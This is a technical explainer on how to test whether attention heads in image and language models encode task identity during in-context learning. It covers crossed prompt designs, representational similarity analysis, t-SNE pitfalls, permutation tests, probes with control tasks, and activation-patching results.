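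The table shows what each kind of test would find for three idealised heads. The task head's output depends only on the rule in the examples, the content head's only on what the query is about, and the format head's only on the layout and language of the prompt.

| Test | Task head | Content head | Format head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, different task | output changes | no change | no change |
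| Same task, different inputs | no change | output changes | no change |
| Same task, same content, different format or language | no change | no change | output changes |
| Examples and query point to different tasks | output matches the task in the examples | output matches the task the query suggests | no change |
| Example answers shuffled | grouping by task weakens or disappears | no change | no change |

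In an ordinary experiment, where every task has its own inputs and layout, the outputs of all three heads would cluster by task.

Shuffling is the hardest of these tests to interpret. GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts shows that some information about the task survives, so a task head might keep part of its grouping. The corruption also has to keep the same words. Opiełka and colleagues change the antonym prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". This removes the rule, but it also replaces adjectives with nouns, so a content head that reads the examples would also respond. Rearranging the original answers avoids this problem.

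Shuffling works even less well for images. If the prompt pairs a photograph of a dog with the mask of a horse, the mask still suggests segmentation.

The examples in a prompt can also conflict with each other. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mix antonym pairs with French translations. These prompts show which task dominates, but they don't separate the influence of the examples from that of the query.

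### Representational similarity analysis

A crossed design produces many outputs per head, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare them with several hypotheses at once. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method for relating brain activity, behaviour and computational models. These are hard to compare directly because a brain scan and a model have different units, so RSA compares the pattern of similarities within each.

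Opiełka and colleagues apply it to a single head as follows:

1. Run the model on every prompt and save the head output at the last token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal).
3. Build a design matrix for the task, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a task and a 0 for every other pair.
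4. Build a second design matrix in the same way for the format.
5. Correlate the similarities with each design matrix, using each pair of prompts once.

The correlation is Spearman's $\rho$, which replaces the values with their ranks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations because a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs should be more similar, but not by how much. A head whose output depends only on the task would have a high task score and a format score near zero.

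Here is a small invented example with eight prompts. There are two tasks, antonyms and translation, in two formats, open-ended and multiple-choice, with two prompts for each combination. Eight prompts make 28 pairs. Suppose that the outputs of a head have these similarities:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Cosine similarity | Average rank (28 = most similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 4 | 0.9 | 26.5 |
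| Different task, same format | 8 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Same task, different format | 8 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Different task, different format | 8 | 0 | 8.5 |

Within either format, the head separates the tasks well. With distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity, the four open-ended prompts alone have a silhouette score of $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8$, much higher than head (26,3)'s 0.36. A researcher who used only open-ended prompts would see two tight clusters.

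With both formats included, the silhouette score by task falls to 0.07. RSA shows that the head's outputs group by format instead. The average rank is 14.5 both for pairs that share a task and for pairs that don't, so the task score is exactly 0. Pairs that share a format have an average rank of 22.5, against 8.5 for the others, and the format score is 0.97. The head distinguishes antonyms from translation within each format, but its output has no common feature that marks antonyms in both formats.

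Opiełka and colleagues describe a real case in Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. A few heads with large causal effects in every format had outputs that clustered by relation on multiple-choice prompts. But for the same relation, these heads' outputs on open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to their outputs on multiple-choice prompts.

A positive task score does not always mean that the grouping carries over between formats. If the similarity between different tasks in the same format were 0 instead of 0.5, the eight prompts would form four unrelated clusters, and the task and format scores would both be 0.47. Taken alone, that task score would suggest moderate invariance, although it comes entirely from pairs in the same format. A safer test uses only pairs from different formats and checks whether those that share a task are more similar than those that don't. They are not more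 similar in either version of the example.

Scores for different design matrices are also hard to compare. If no two similarities are equal and a fraction $p$ of the pairs have a 1 in the design matrix, the highest possible Spearman score for a large set of prompts is about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The 2026 study by Opiełka and colleagues uses 1,050 prompts, covering seven relations in three formats, two of them open-ended. About 14% of prompt pairs share a relation, and about 56% share a question type (open-ended or not). The highest possible scores are therefore about 0.60 for relation and 0.86 for question type, so a head that scores 0.5 on both is closer to the maximum for relation. Comparing two heads on the same design matrix avoids this problem because both have the same maximum.

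Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's $\rho$ tends to overrate hypotheses that predict many ties, as a matrix of ones and zeros does, relative to hypotheses that make finer predictions. This would matter if a researcher compared the task matrix with, say, a graded measure of how similar the photographs look. For such comparisons they recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, another rank correlation, which takes longer to compute.

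### Applying the design to head (26,3)

The simplest test of the brightness explanation is to darken the example input and the query in every task. Segmentation would then map a dark photograph to a mask, and colorization would map a dark grey picture to a dark colour one. If head (26,3) responds only to the brightness of the inputs, its variance-ratio score should fall to nearly zero.

A stricter test would give all four tasks the same query. The researcher would make the query by halving a photograph's brightness, removing its colour and blacking out a square, then do the same to the example input. Only the example output would differ between tasks. For brightening it would be brighter but still grey and incomplete, and for colourisation it would be in colour but still dark and incomplete. For in-painting it would be complete but still dark and grey, and for segmentation it would be a mask.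 Any grouping by task would then have to depend on the example output.

The output images need matching too, since only segmentation produces black-and-white ones. A researcher can compare segmentation with a new task that paints the lightest areas of a photograph white and the rest black, choosing the cut-off for each photograph so that the result contains as much white as the segmentation mask. A head that tracks the range of colours in the prompt would then give similar outputs for both tasks, while a head that stores task identity would still separate them.

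A conflict prompt would combine a segmentation example with a grey query. If the output of head (26,3) falls among its outputs for segmentation prompts, the head depends on the example. If it falls among the outputs for colorization prompts, the head depends on how the query looks.

These tests work only if the model can do the altered tasks. MAE-VQGAN may have seen few pictures that are dark, grey and incomplete at once. If it fills the blank cell with something unrelated, the clusters may be missing only because the model did not work out the task. The researcher would need to keep only prompts on which the model does reasonably well, as Hojel and colleagues did. Performance should also be similar across tasks, because otherwise differences in difficulty could again explain the clusters.

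### When output style is part of the task

Any two tasks must differ in their outputs for at least one input, because two rules that always gave the same output would be the same rule. An experimenter can at most match the overall mix of outputs while changing which input each output goes with. "Next" and "previous" allow this, because both turn the days of the week into the days of the week. In images, copying photographs and mirroring them would come close, since the mirrored photographs have the same colours, brightness and objects as the originals.

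In segmentation and colorization, the kind of output can't change while the task stays the same. A mask that looked like a colour photograph would no longer be a mask, just as translating into French requires French words. For these tasks, a head that signals "the output is black and white" carries part of what defines the task, so calling the signal a mere confound would be too strong. But the signal doesn't specify the whole task, because a black-and-white output could be a mask of the foreground, a mask of the background or a drawing of the edges.

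Experiments can help separate a task's rule from the style of its outputs. An experimenter can keep the rule and change the style, for instance by drawing the foreground mask in red on blue, or keep the black-and-white style and change the rule, for instance by asking for edges. If a head groups the red-and-blue masks with the black-and-white masks and separates both from the edge drawings, its output depends on more than colour. It could still depend on another feature the masks share, such as large areas of a single colour. If the experimenter kept removing such features, the results would eventually no longer count as segmentation.

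## How far can cluster plots, cluster scores and probes be trusted?

Even with well-chosen prompts, a plot or score can make weak clusters look strong or hide task information that the head carries.

### How t-SNE builds a picture

The plots in the image study come from t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. The method starts from the distances between points, which here are the outputs of one head on different prompts. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, write out the steps. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to all other points $j$ into shares that add up to 1:

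$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Near neighbours get large shares and distant points get almost nothing. The algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point spreads its shares over roughly the same number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50.

Next, t-SNE averages the two shares for each pair of points and rescales them, which gives $P_{ij}$. It places all the points on a plane and calculates similar shares $Q_{ij}$ from their distances there. Then it moves the points around to reduce the mismatch

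$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

The mismatch is large when close neighbours are placed far apart on the plane, but it hardly changes when two distant points are placed the wrong distance apart, because their $P_{ij}$ is close to zero.

### Misleading sizes, distances and groups

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on simple invented datasets to see what it distorts. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size in the plot, because $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density. Another dataset had three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another pair. At low perplexity, the three clusters looked equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances roughly correctly, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried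 did.

The plot for head (26,3) therefore can't show whether its outputs for colorization are closer to those for in-painting or to those for segmentation. It may also hide prompts that fall between two tasks. Similarly, in a plot of human genomes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025).

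The perplexity setting can also make false clusters appear or hide real ones. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single 100-dimensional cloud of random noise, and at perplexity 2 the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters. *ENS-t-SNE* (2022) shows the opposite error with 400 points that form two real clusters, which appeared in the t-SNE plot at perplexity 100 but not at perplexity 3. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to display at any perplexity tried.

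Hojel and colleagues don't give the perplexity of their plots. This matters most for the low-scoring head (27,5), whose many small clusters they attribute to input semantics. t-SNE also produces small clumps from noise when the perplexity is low. One check is to shuffle each coordinate of the head's output separately across prompts, which destroys any real groups, and plot the result at the same perplexity. If the small clusters remain, they come from t-SNE.

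A t-SNE plot also doesn't show how strong a grouping is. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset there is another with an arbitrarily small silhouette score and the same t-SNE plots. This is possible because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves $P_{j|i}$ unchanged. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels.

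For example, suppose that outputs from the same task are at distance 1 and outputs from different tasks are at distance 2, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{97} \approx 9.85$ and $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The silhouette score falls to 0.015, but the plot stays the same. By the same theorem, the plot for head (26,3), whose silhouette score is 0.36, could equally have come from data with a score of 0.036.

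Bergam and colleagues also found that a single point can affect a t-SNE plot too much or too little. When they added one point at the centre of a dataset of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. But t-SNE also tends to place outliers in the nearest group, so a prompt on which a head behaves very differently may look ordinary.

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) and other papers have shown that t-SNE displays clusters in the data if they are round and far enough apart. But clusters in a plot do not imply equally strong clusters in the data. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses and testing them separately on the original data.

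### The best of 512 heads

Cluster scores avoid the distortions of t-SNE if the researcher calculates them from the full head outputs. But if the researcher calculates hundreds of scores and reports the best, that score may be high by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known warning about this problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck.

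The image study searched 512 heads. A permutation test can show how high the best of 512 would score if none of them responded to the task:

1. Calculate the score of every head and note the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the task labels among the prompts, recalculate all 512 scores, and note the highest.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times, which gives $B$ highest scores that arose by chance.
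4. Calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles whose highest score is at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If every task uses the same photographs, the shuffle should swap labels only among versions of the same photograph, so that each shuffled group still contains every photograph once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula. Its smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.01 with 100 shuffles. Using the highest score from each shuffle corrects for the number of heads. The alternative is to test each head separately and divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 512, which gives about 0.0001. Reaching that threshold takes at least 10,239 shuffles.

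Hojel and colleagues report no such test, but a rough calculation suggests that their best heads would pass easily. If a head's output were unrelated to the task, the averages for the four tasks would still differ slightly by chance. With 100 independent prompts per task, the expected ratio of between-task to within-task variance would be about $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 0.0075$. This ratio varies most by chance when the output varies along a single direction. Even if that were true of all 512 heads, and their outputs were roughly normally distributed, the highest ratio would exceed about 0.05 only one time in 20. With 25 prompts per task, that threshold would be about 0.25. Head (26,3) scored 2.17 and head (11,3) scored 1.08, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either score.

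However, the two randomly picked heads in the final version of the paper scored 0.13 and 0.23, and they would also pass the test with 100 prompts per task. Passing therefore shows only that a head's outputs vary with something that differs between the tasks, not that the head stores task identity.

Picking the highest-scoring head also inflates its reported score, because that head is likely to be both good and lucky. Choosing the head on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another set, made from different photographs, corrects for this. With this many prompts, the correction is probably small for whole heads, but it could be larger for a search over the model's roughly 82,000 single positions within heads.

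### Comparison with a random network

Chance is an easy baseline to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a stricter one, which is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. That network has learned nothing, so anything the analysis finds in it comes from the inputs and the architecture.

The paper tries this with linear probes on three tasks. The first is telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. The second task is identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. The third is predicting the coordinates of places from their names, using a small language model, Pythia-160M.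 The model's input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones.

The image study does not compare its scores with those of a random network. A random network would probably separate the four tasks to some degree, because dark, grey and partly black queries have different pixel values and random weights preserve some of that difference. The useful measure for head (26,3) is therefore how far its score exceeds the best score in copies of MAE-VQGAN with random weights.

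### Four tasks or forty

Four groups are easy to separate. In the image study, a head could tell the four tasks apart using three yes-or-no features: whether the prompt contains a black-and-white mask, whether the query is grey, and whether the query is dark. In-painting would have none of these features.

Even features with no connection to the rules often suffice. Suppose a head responds to three such features and each task has each of them with a probability of one half. There are eight possible combinations, and the chance that four tasks all get different ones is

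$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{8} \approx 0.41$$

With 40 tasks it is zero, because eight combinations are too few for each task to have its own. Telling 40 tasks apart takes at least six yes-or-no features.

Having only four tasks also limits how much extra prompts can help. Running 1,000 prompts per task instead of 100 would give a more precise average output for each task, but there would still be only four averages. Many features of the prompts could explain the pattern among four averages, far more than could explain a pattern among 40.

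A larger set of tasks helps most if some of the tasks share their inputs, since 40 tasks with separate vocabularies could still form 40 clusters because of vocabulary alone. Silhouette scores from small and large sets aren't comparable, because the nearest other group is usually closer when there are more tasks.

### A head that carries the task without clustering

So far the errors have mostly made a head look better than it is, but errors can also make a head look worse. For example, a head's output might have 64 coordinates. The first averages +1 on prompts for one task and -1 on prompts for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each task. The other 63 depend only on the content of the input, and each has a variance of 1.

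With equal numbers of prompts, the between-task variance is 1, all of it from the first coordinate. The within-task variance is $63 + 0.1^2 = 63.01$. The variance ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1}{63.01} \approx 0.016$$

Two outputs from the same task have an average squared distance of about 126, and a difference in task adds only 4. Content makes the squared distances vary by about 22 from pair to pair, so a point's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to come from the other task as from its own. The tasks would be thoroughly mixed in a t-SNE plot. The silhouette score is about 0.015, which is lower than the 0.022 of the lowest-scoring head in the image study.

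Yet a classifier that predicts the task from the sign of the first coordinate alone would make almost no errors, because the coordinate would have to deviate by ten standard deviations to change sign.

The variance ratio doesn't detect the task because it sums variance over all the coordinates, and the 63 irrelevant ones outweigh the relevant one. Matrices in later layers can avoid this by giving the first coordinate a large weight and the others none.

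If two such coordinates marked four tasks, the ratio would be $2/62.02 \approx 0.032$, close to the scores of the two lowest heads in the image study. So the mixed clusters of head (27,5) don't show that it lacks task identity. It could respond mainly to picture content and also carry a small, reliable mark for the task.

### Linear probes

A linear probe can find such a mark even if we don't know where it is. For each task $t$, the probe has a list of weights $w_t$, one per coordinate, and a constant $b_t$. Given a head output $h$, it calculates $w_t \cdot h + b_t$ for every task and picks the task with the highest result. Training adjusts the weights until the picks match the labels as well as possible. In the 64-dimensional example, the probe would learn a large weight for the first coordinate and small weights for the others.

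Probes can also give false negatives. Suppose a head outputs (1, 1) or (-1, -1) on the first task, depending on the input, and (1, -1) or (-1, 1) on the second. The two coordinates together always identify the task, but the outputs for each task average to zero and no linear probe can separate them. Training a small neural network on the same outputs would show whether the linear probe had missed something.

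A more common worry is that the probe succeeds too easily. A two-way probe on 64 coordinates has 65 adjustable numbers, so it can almost always fit 65 prompts perfectly, even with random labels. Testing the probe on new prompts reveals this memorisation only if they differ enough from the old ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the classic check. They were studying probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. For example, every "dog" might count as a verb and every "run" as a preposition. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by learning which word has which label. Since the same words recur in the test sentences, this works on new sentences too. Hewitt and Liang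 defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

The equivalent control for an attention head assigns each photograph or query word a random "task" label and uses that label in every prompt containing the input. A probe that predicts these labels well can recognise individual inputs. If each real task has its own inputs, the probe's accuracy on the real tasks may come from recognising those inputs.

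Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the control task's random labels can't be present in the representation. If a representation identifies the word, it already contains what a probe needs to look up the word's label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's errors, so a probe that needs a lot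 of training data to succeed gets a worse score.

Control tasks are still used, but a probe can have high selectivity because it detects a confound. A probe that identified low-light prompts by their darkness would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it detected only brightness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too generous where confounds are present.

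*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position, and the paper designs its controls to account for this. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position remains as predictive as before but nothing else predicts the label. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

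The same idea would work for brightness in the image study. A researcher would sort the prompts into narrow bands of brightness, shuffle the task labels within each band, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe did no better than the control, it would have found nothing beyond brightness.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe detects. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. The parity probes were clearly detecting something real, but a probe would do equally well on information that no later layer uses. Deleting the direction that a probe has found doesn't settle whether the model uses the information either. Deletion "is not a necessity test", in the words of the paper's subtitle,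 because the model may hold the same information in another direction, which a newly trained probe could find.

### What to report about one head

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their comparisons, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For a single attention head, a sound observational report would contain:

- the number of heads and positions the researchers searched, how they chose this one, and the scores of all the others
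- the number of tasks and prompts, and which inputs and formats the tasks share
- the exact formula for the cluster score, and its value on held-out prompts with new inputs, with a margin of error
- the highest scores across all heads after shuffling the task labels, and in copies of the network with random weights
- the same score with the outputs grouped by content and by format instead of by task
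- the held-out accuracy of a linear probe, which pairs of tasks it confuses, and its accuracy on control labels
- any t-SNE plots at several perplexities, with the values given
- a claim limited to what observation can support, such as "on these four tasks, the task is readable from this head".

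## Did interventions on the image model confirm the heads that cluster?

Hojel and colleagues also tested whether the task transfers. They averaged head outputs over runs with an example, inserted the averages into runs without one, and measured how well the model then did the task. They did not remove any heads from ordinary runs, so these experiments don't test whether the model normally uses the heads.

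### How the search works

For each task, the researchers averaged the output of every head at every token position over 100 prompts. They then gave the model only a query, in the bottom left cell of the grid, and had it fill in the bottom right cell. Without the top row, the encoder processes 50 tokens instead of 148, and the decoder 99 instead of 197. As the model ran, they replaced some of the head outputs with the task's averages.

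Choosing which outputs to overwrite is difficult because there are $2^{512}$ possible sets of whole heads alone. Hojel and colleagues reduced the number of choices by grouping the positions within each head. A decoder head has three groups: the CLS token, the 49 query patches and the 49 patches of the blank cell. An encoder head has only the first two, which makes 1,152 groups across all heads.

They searched for a good set with REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from the results of random trials:

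1. Give each group $i$ a weight $\theta_i$, and overwrite the group with probability $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta_i})$. Every weight starts at -1, which means a probability of about 27%.
2. For each of ten training images, draw 32 random sets of groups and run the model once with each set.
3. Measure the loss of each run, meaning how far the output is from the correct one.
4. Adjust the weights so that sets with a low loss become more likely.
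5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 600 times, checking performance on held-out images every 50 rounds, and keep the best version.

The whole search takes 192,000 runs per task. The adjustment in step 4 follows the gradient of the expected loss, which for a single group works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i (1 - p_i)\,(L_{\text{in}} - L_{\text{out}})$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the average loss of the sets that include the group and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the average loss of the sets that leave it out. To take invented numbers, if these are 0.5 and 0.7 at the start of the search, the gradient is $0.197 \times (-0.2) \approx -0.039$. Reducing the loss means moving against the gradient, so $\theta_i$ rises and the search includes the group more often.

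The search scores each group by how it performs alongside the others in the set, so it can find groups that work only in combination. Causal mediation analysis, the method Todd and colleagues used to rank heads in GPT-J, tests one head at a time and can miss such combinations. But the search doesn't penalize large sets. A group that makes no difference has $L_{\text{in}} = L_{\text{out}}$, so nothing in the search favors removing it, and a successful set may contain many groups that have no effect.

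### Results on the four tasks

Hojel and colleagues evaluated each method on 1,000 prompt-query pairs from each of four splits of the validation images. They measured segmentation by mean IoU (intersection over union) and the other tasks by mean squared error. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the area covered by either. They don't give the scale of the errors, so only the comparisons between methods are meaningful.

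| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Low-light error (lower is better) | Colorization error (lower is better) | In-painting error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with one example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Learned set, one for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Learned set, same places for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search in high-scoring layers | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
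| Greedy search in random layers | 0.090 | 1.825 | 0.568 | 0.875 |
| Causal mediation, top 25% | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Top-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |

With a learned set for each task, the model did at least as well as with an example in the prompt. Its error was 33% lower on low-light enhancement, 27% lower on colorization and 13% lower on in-painting. Segmentation improved only slightly, with 0.03 more overlap on two of the four splits and no difference on the other two.

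The comparison favours the learned sets, because the averages draw on 100 prompts and the search uses ten more images, while the ordinary run has one example. Hojel and colleagues note that the original model depends heavily on the particular prompt and often produces colours that are too bright on low-light images. *PANICL* (2025) proposes a way to make such models less reliant on a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts would remove the quirks of any one example, which could explain much of the improvement. Putting an example back in the prompt while keeping the inserted averages made little difference. The in-painting error fell from 0.480 to 0.454, and the other three results got slightly worse.

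The image results lack an important baseline, which is the model's performance with only the query and no inserted averages. In three of the tasks, the query is visibly dark, grey or partly black, so the model might partly restore it without being told the task. Copying a grey photograph might also give a fairly low colorization error. It's therefore hard to say how much of the performance on these tasks comes from the averages.

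Segmentation is the best evidence of transfer. The query is an ordinary photograph, and nothing in it indicates that the output should be a black-and-white mask. The averages come from other photographs, so they can't contain the outline of the object in the query. The model still produces masks that follow the object, including fine details. Evidently the averages cause the model to make a mask, and the mask's shape comes from the query.

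### Do high scores identify the right positions?

Hojel and colleagues inserted the averages at the positions with the highest variance-ratio scores, using the same number of positions as in their learned sets. The results were worse than with random positions on all four tasks, and on low-light enhancement the error was about seven times that of the original model. If a high score marked a task vector, inserting the averages at these positions should have worked well.

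The comparison with random positions is less clear in the results for individual splits. The top-scoring positions did worse than random ones in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and split, equally well in two and better in two. On segmentation they did worse on only two of the four splits. The random results also vary a lot, with an in-painting error of 1.2 on one split and 3.8 on another. High scores clearly aren't enough to identify a set of positions that works, but these results don't establish that a high-scoring position is a worse choice than a random one.

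The failure could have several causes. Hojel and colleagues favour the explanation that the model also needs averages at positions with other functions, such as representing the layout of inputs and outputs in the grid. A run without an example lacks that layout, and a score for variation between tasks would not detect it because the layout is the same in every task.

Interactions between positions could also be responsible. Two heads might have useful effects separately but overshoot when both are overwritten, or one might work only together with a low-scoring partner. The results for causal mediation fit this explanation. Choosing positions by their individual causal effect worked better than choosing them at random or by their scores on all four tasks, but much worse than searching for a set. The same was true when Hojel and colleagues applied their search to Llama 2 7B, an open language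 model, without examples in the prompt:

| Task | Heads chosen one at a time | Learned set | Ordinary prompt with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 69.1% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Present to past tense | 88.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Country to capital | 82.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise searches for a set of heads in models that take both images and text, and inserts the heads' average outputs at the last token.

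The insertion may also have failed because the averages come from runs on a full grid. In those runs, a head at a query patch might take half of its information from the example pair. Inserting its average output into a run without an example would give later layers an output that reflects an example alongside others that don't, a combination that may never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that interaction effects in patching experiments grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. A failed insertion therefore doesn't prove that a head lacks task information.

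### Using the score to choose layers

The score was more useful for narrowing down a search. For the greedy search, Hojel and colleagues added up the scores in each of the 32 layers and kept the 17 layers with the highest totals. They tried 100 random sets within those layers, started from the best one, then went through the layers, switching groups on or off whenever this improved the result. On segmentation, the search reached 0.320, against 0.090 for the same search in randomly chosen layers. It also did much better on low-light enhancement and in-painting, but only slightly better on colorization (0.555 against 0.568, where lower is better).

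This suggests that the score contains some information about which layers matter. But part of the advantage may come from how the researchers calculated the totals. A decoder layer has more token positions than an encoder layer, so its total includes more scores. The ranking therefore favours the decoder, which matters more for these tasks. A random choice of 17 layers would include about four of the eight decoder layers on average, while the ranked choice could include all of them.

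A greedy search restricted to the decoder gives some idea of how much the number of decoder layers matters. The search uses all eight decoder layers, so the score affects only the order in which it visits them. It reached 0.26 on segmentation, closing about three-quarters of the gap between random and high-scoring layers. The number of decoder layers may not explain everything, since a search restricted to the encoder reached 0.19, twice the result for random layers. A fairer control would draw many random selections, each with the same number of decoder layers as the ranked one.

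Even a fair result would support only the choice of layers, because the greedy search keeps or rejects whole layers by their total score. It doesn't test whether the high-scoring heads within a good layer are the ones that help.

### Parts of heads work better than whole heads

Hojel and colleagues also repeated the REINFORCE search with two other units, single token positions and whole heads.

| Unit | Number of units | Segmentation (higher is better) | Low-light error | Colorization error | In-painting error |
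|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 31,872 | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Group of positions | 1,152 | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
| Whole head | 512 | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Intervening on single positions and on groups worked about equally well. The main results for each task appear to use whichever of the two did better. With groups, the segmentation score is 0.338, the same as with an ordinary prompt. Intervening on whole heads did worse than an ordinary prompt on every task.

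Any set of whole heads is also a set of groups, so a perfect search over groups could never do worse than one over whole heads on the images it was optimising for. A better score for groups could mean that splitting heads helps, or that the search over whole heads failed to find a good set. The greedy search did fail in this way, scoring 0.14 with whole heads and 0.28 with whole layers, although every set of layers is also a set of heads. Hojel and colleagues suggest that the layer search was less likely to get stuck because it had fewer choices. This explanation seems less likely for REINFORCE, which did well with single positions despite having 62 times as many choices as with whole heads.

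A more plausible explanation is that a head does different things at different positions. Overwriting a head at the query patches replaces whatever it was contributing about the photograph with an average over 100 other photographs. That could damage the output even if the same head carries useful task information at the blank cell. The variance-ratio scores also differ between quadrants within one head. Head (26,3) may therefore carry the task at some positions but not at others.

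### The decoder matters more than the encoder

When Hojel and colleagues restricted the REINFORCE search to the encoder, the segmentation score averaged 0.125 across the four splits, below the 0.170 for random positions. Restricting the search to the decoder gave 0.31, and allowing both gave 0.325. Adding the encoder therefore helped only slightly on average, and not at all on one split, though the researchers consider both parts essential. The encoder contributed more in the greedy search, where adding it to the decoder raised the average from 0.26 to 0.32.

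These results make head (26,3), in the decoder, a better candidate than head (11,3), in the encoder. They don't show that either head is involved. They also don't show that the encoder lacks task information in ordinary runs, because changing the encoder's outputs may have a different effect when there is no example for it to process.

The decoder's importance also raises the concern that the averages may capture what outputs look like rather than which task the model is doing. The decoder is close to the output, and the researchers calculated a separate average for each position in the blank cell, so the averages could contain a rough picture of a typical output, such as the usual brightness of a photograph or a white area near the centre of a mask. A typical brightness would help reduce the error on dark images even if the model did not represent the rule "brighten this photograph".

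### What an average retains

Averaging over 100 prompts removes most of what is specific to one photograph but keeps everything the prompts for a task have in common, including their appearance. The transfer results therefore don't rule out the confounds that affect the clusters.

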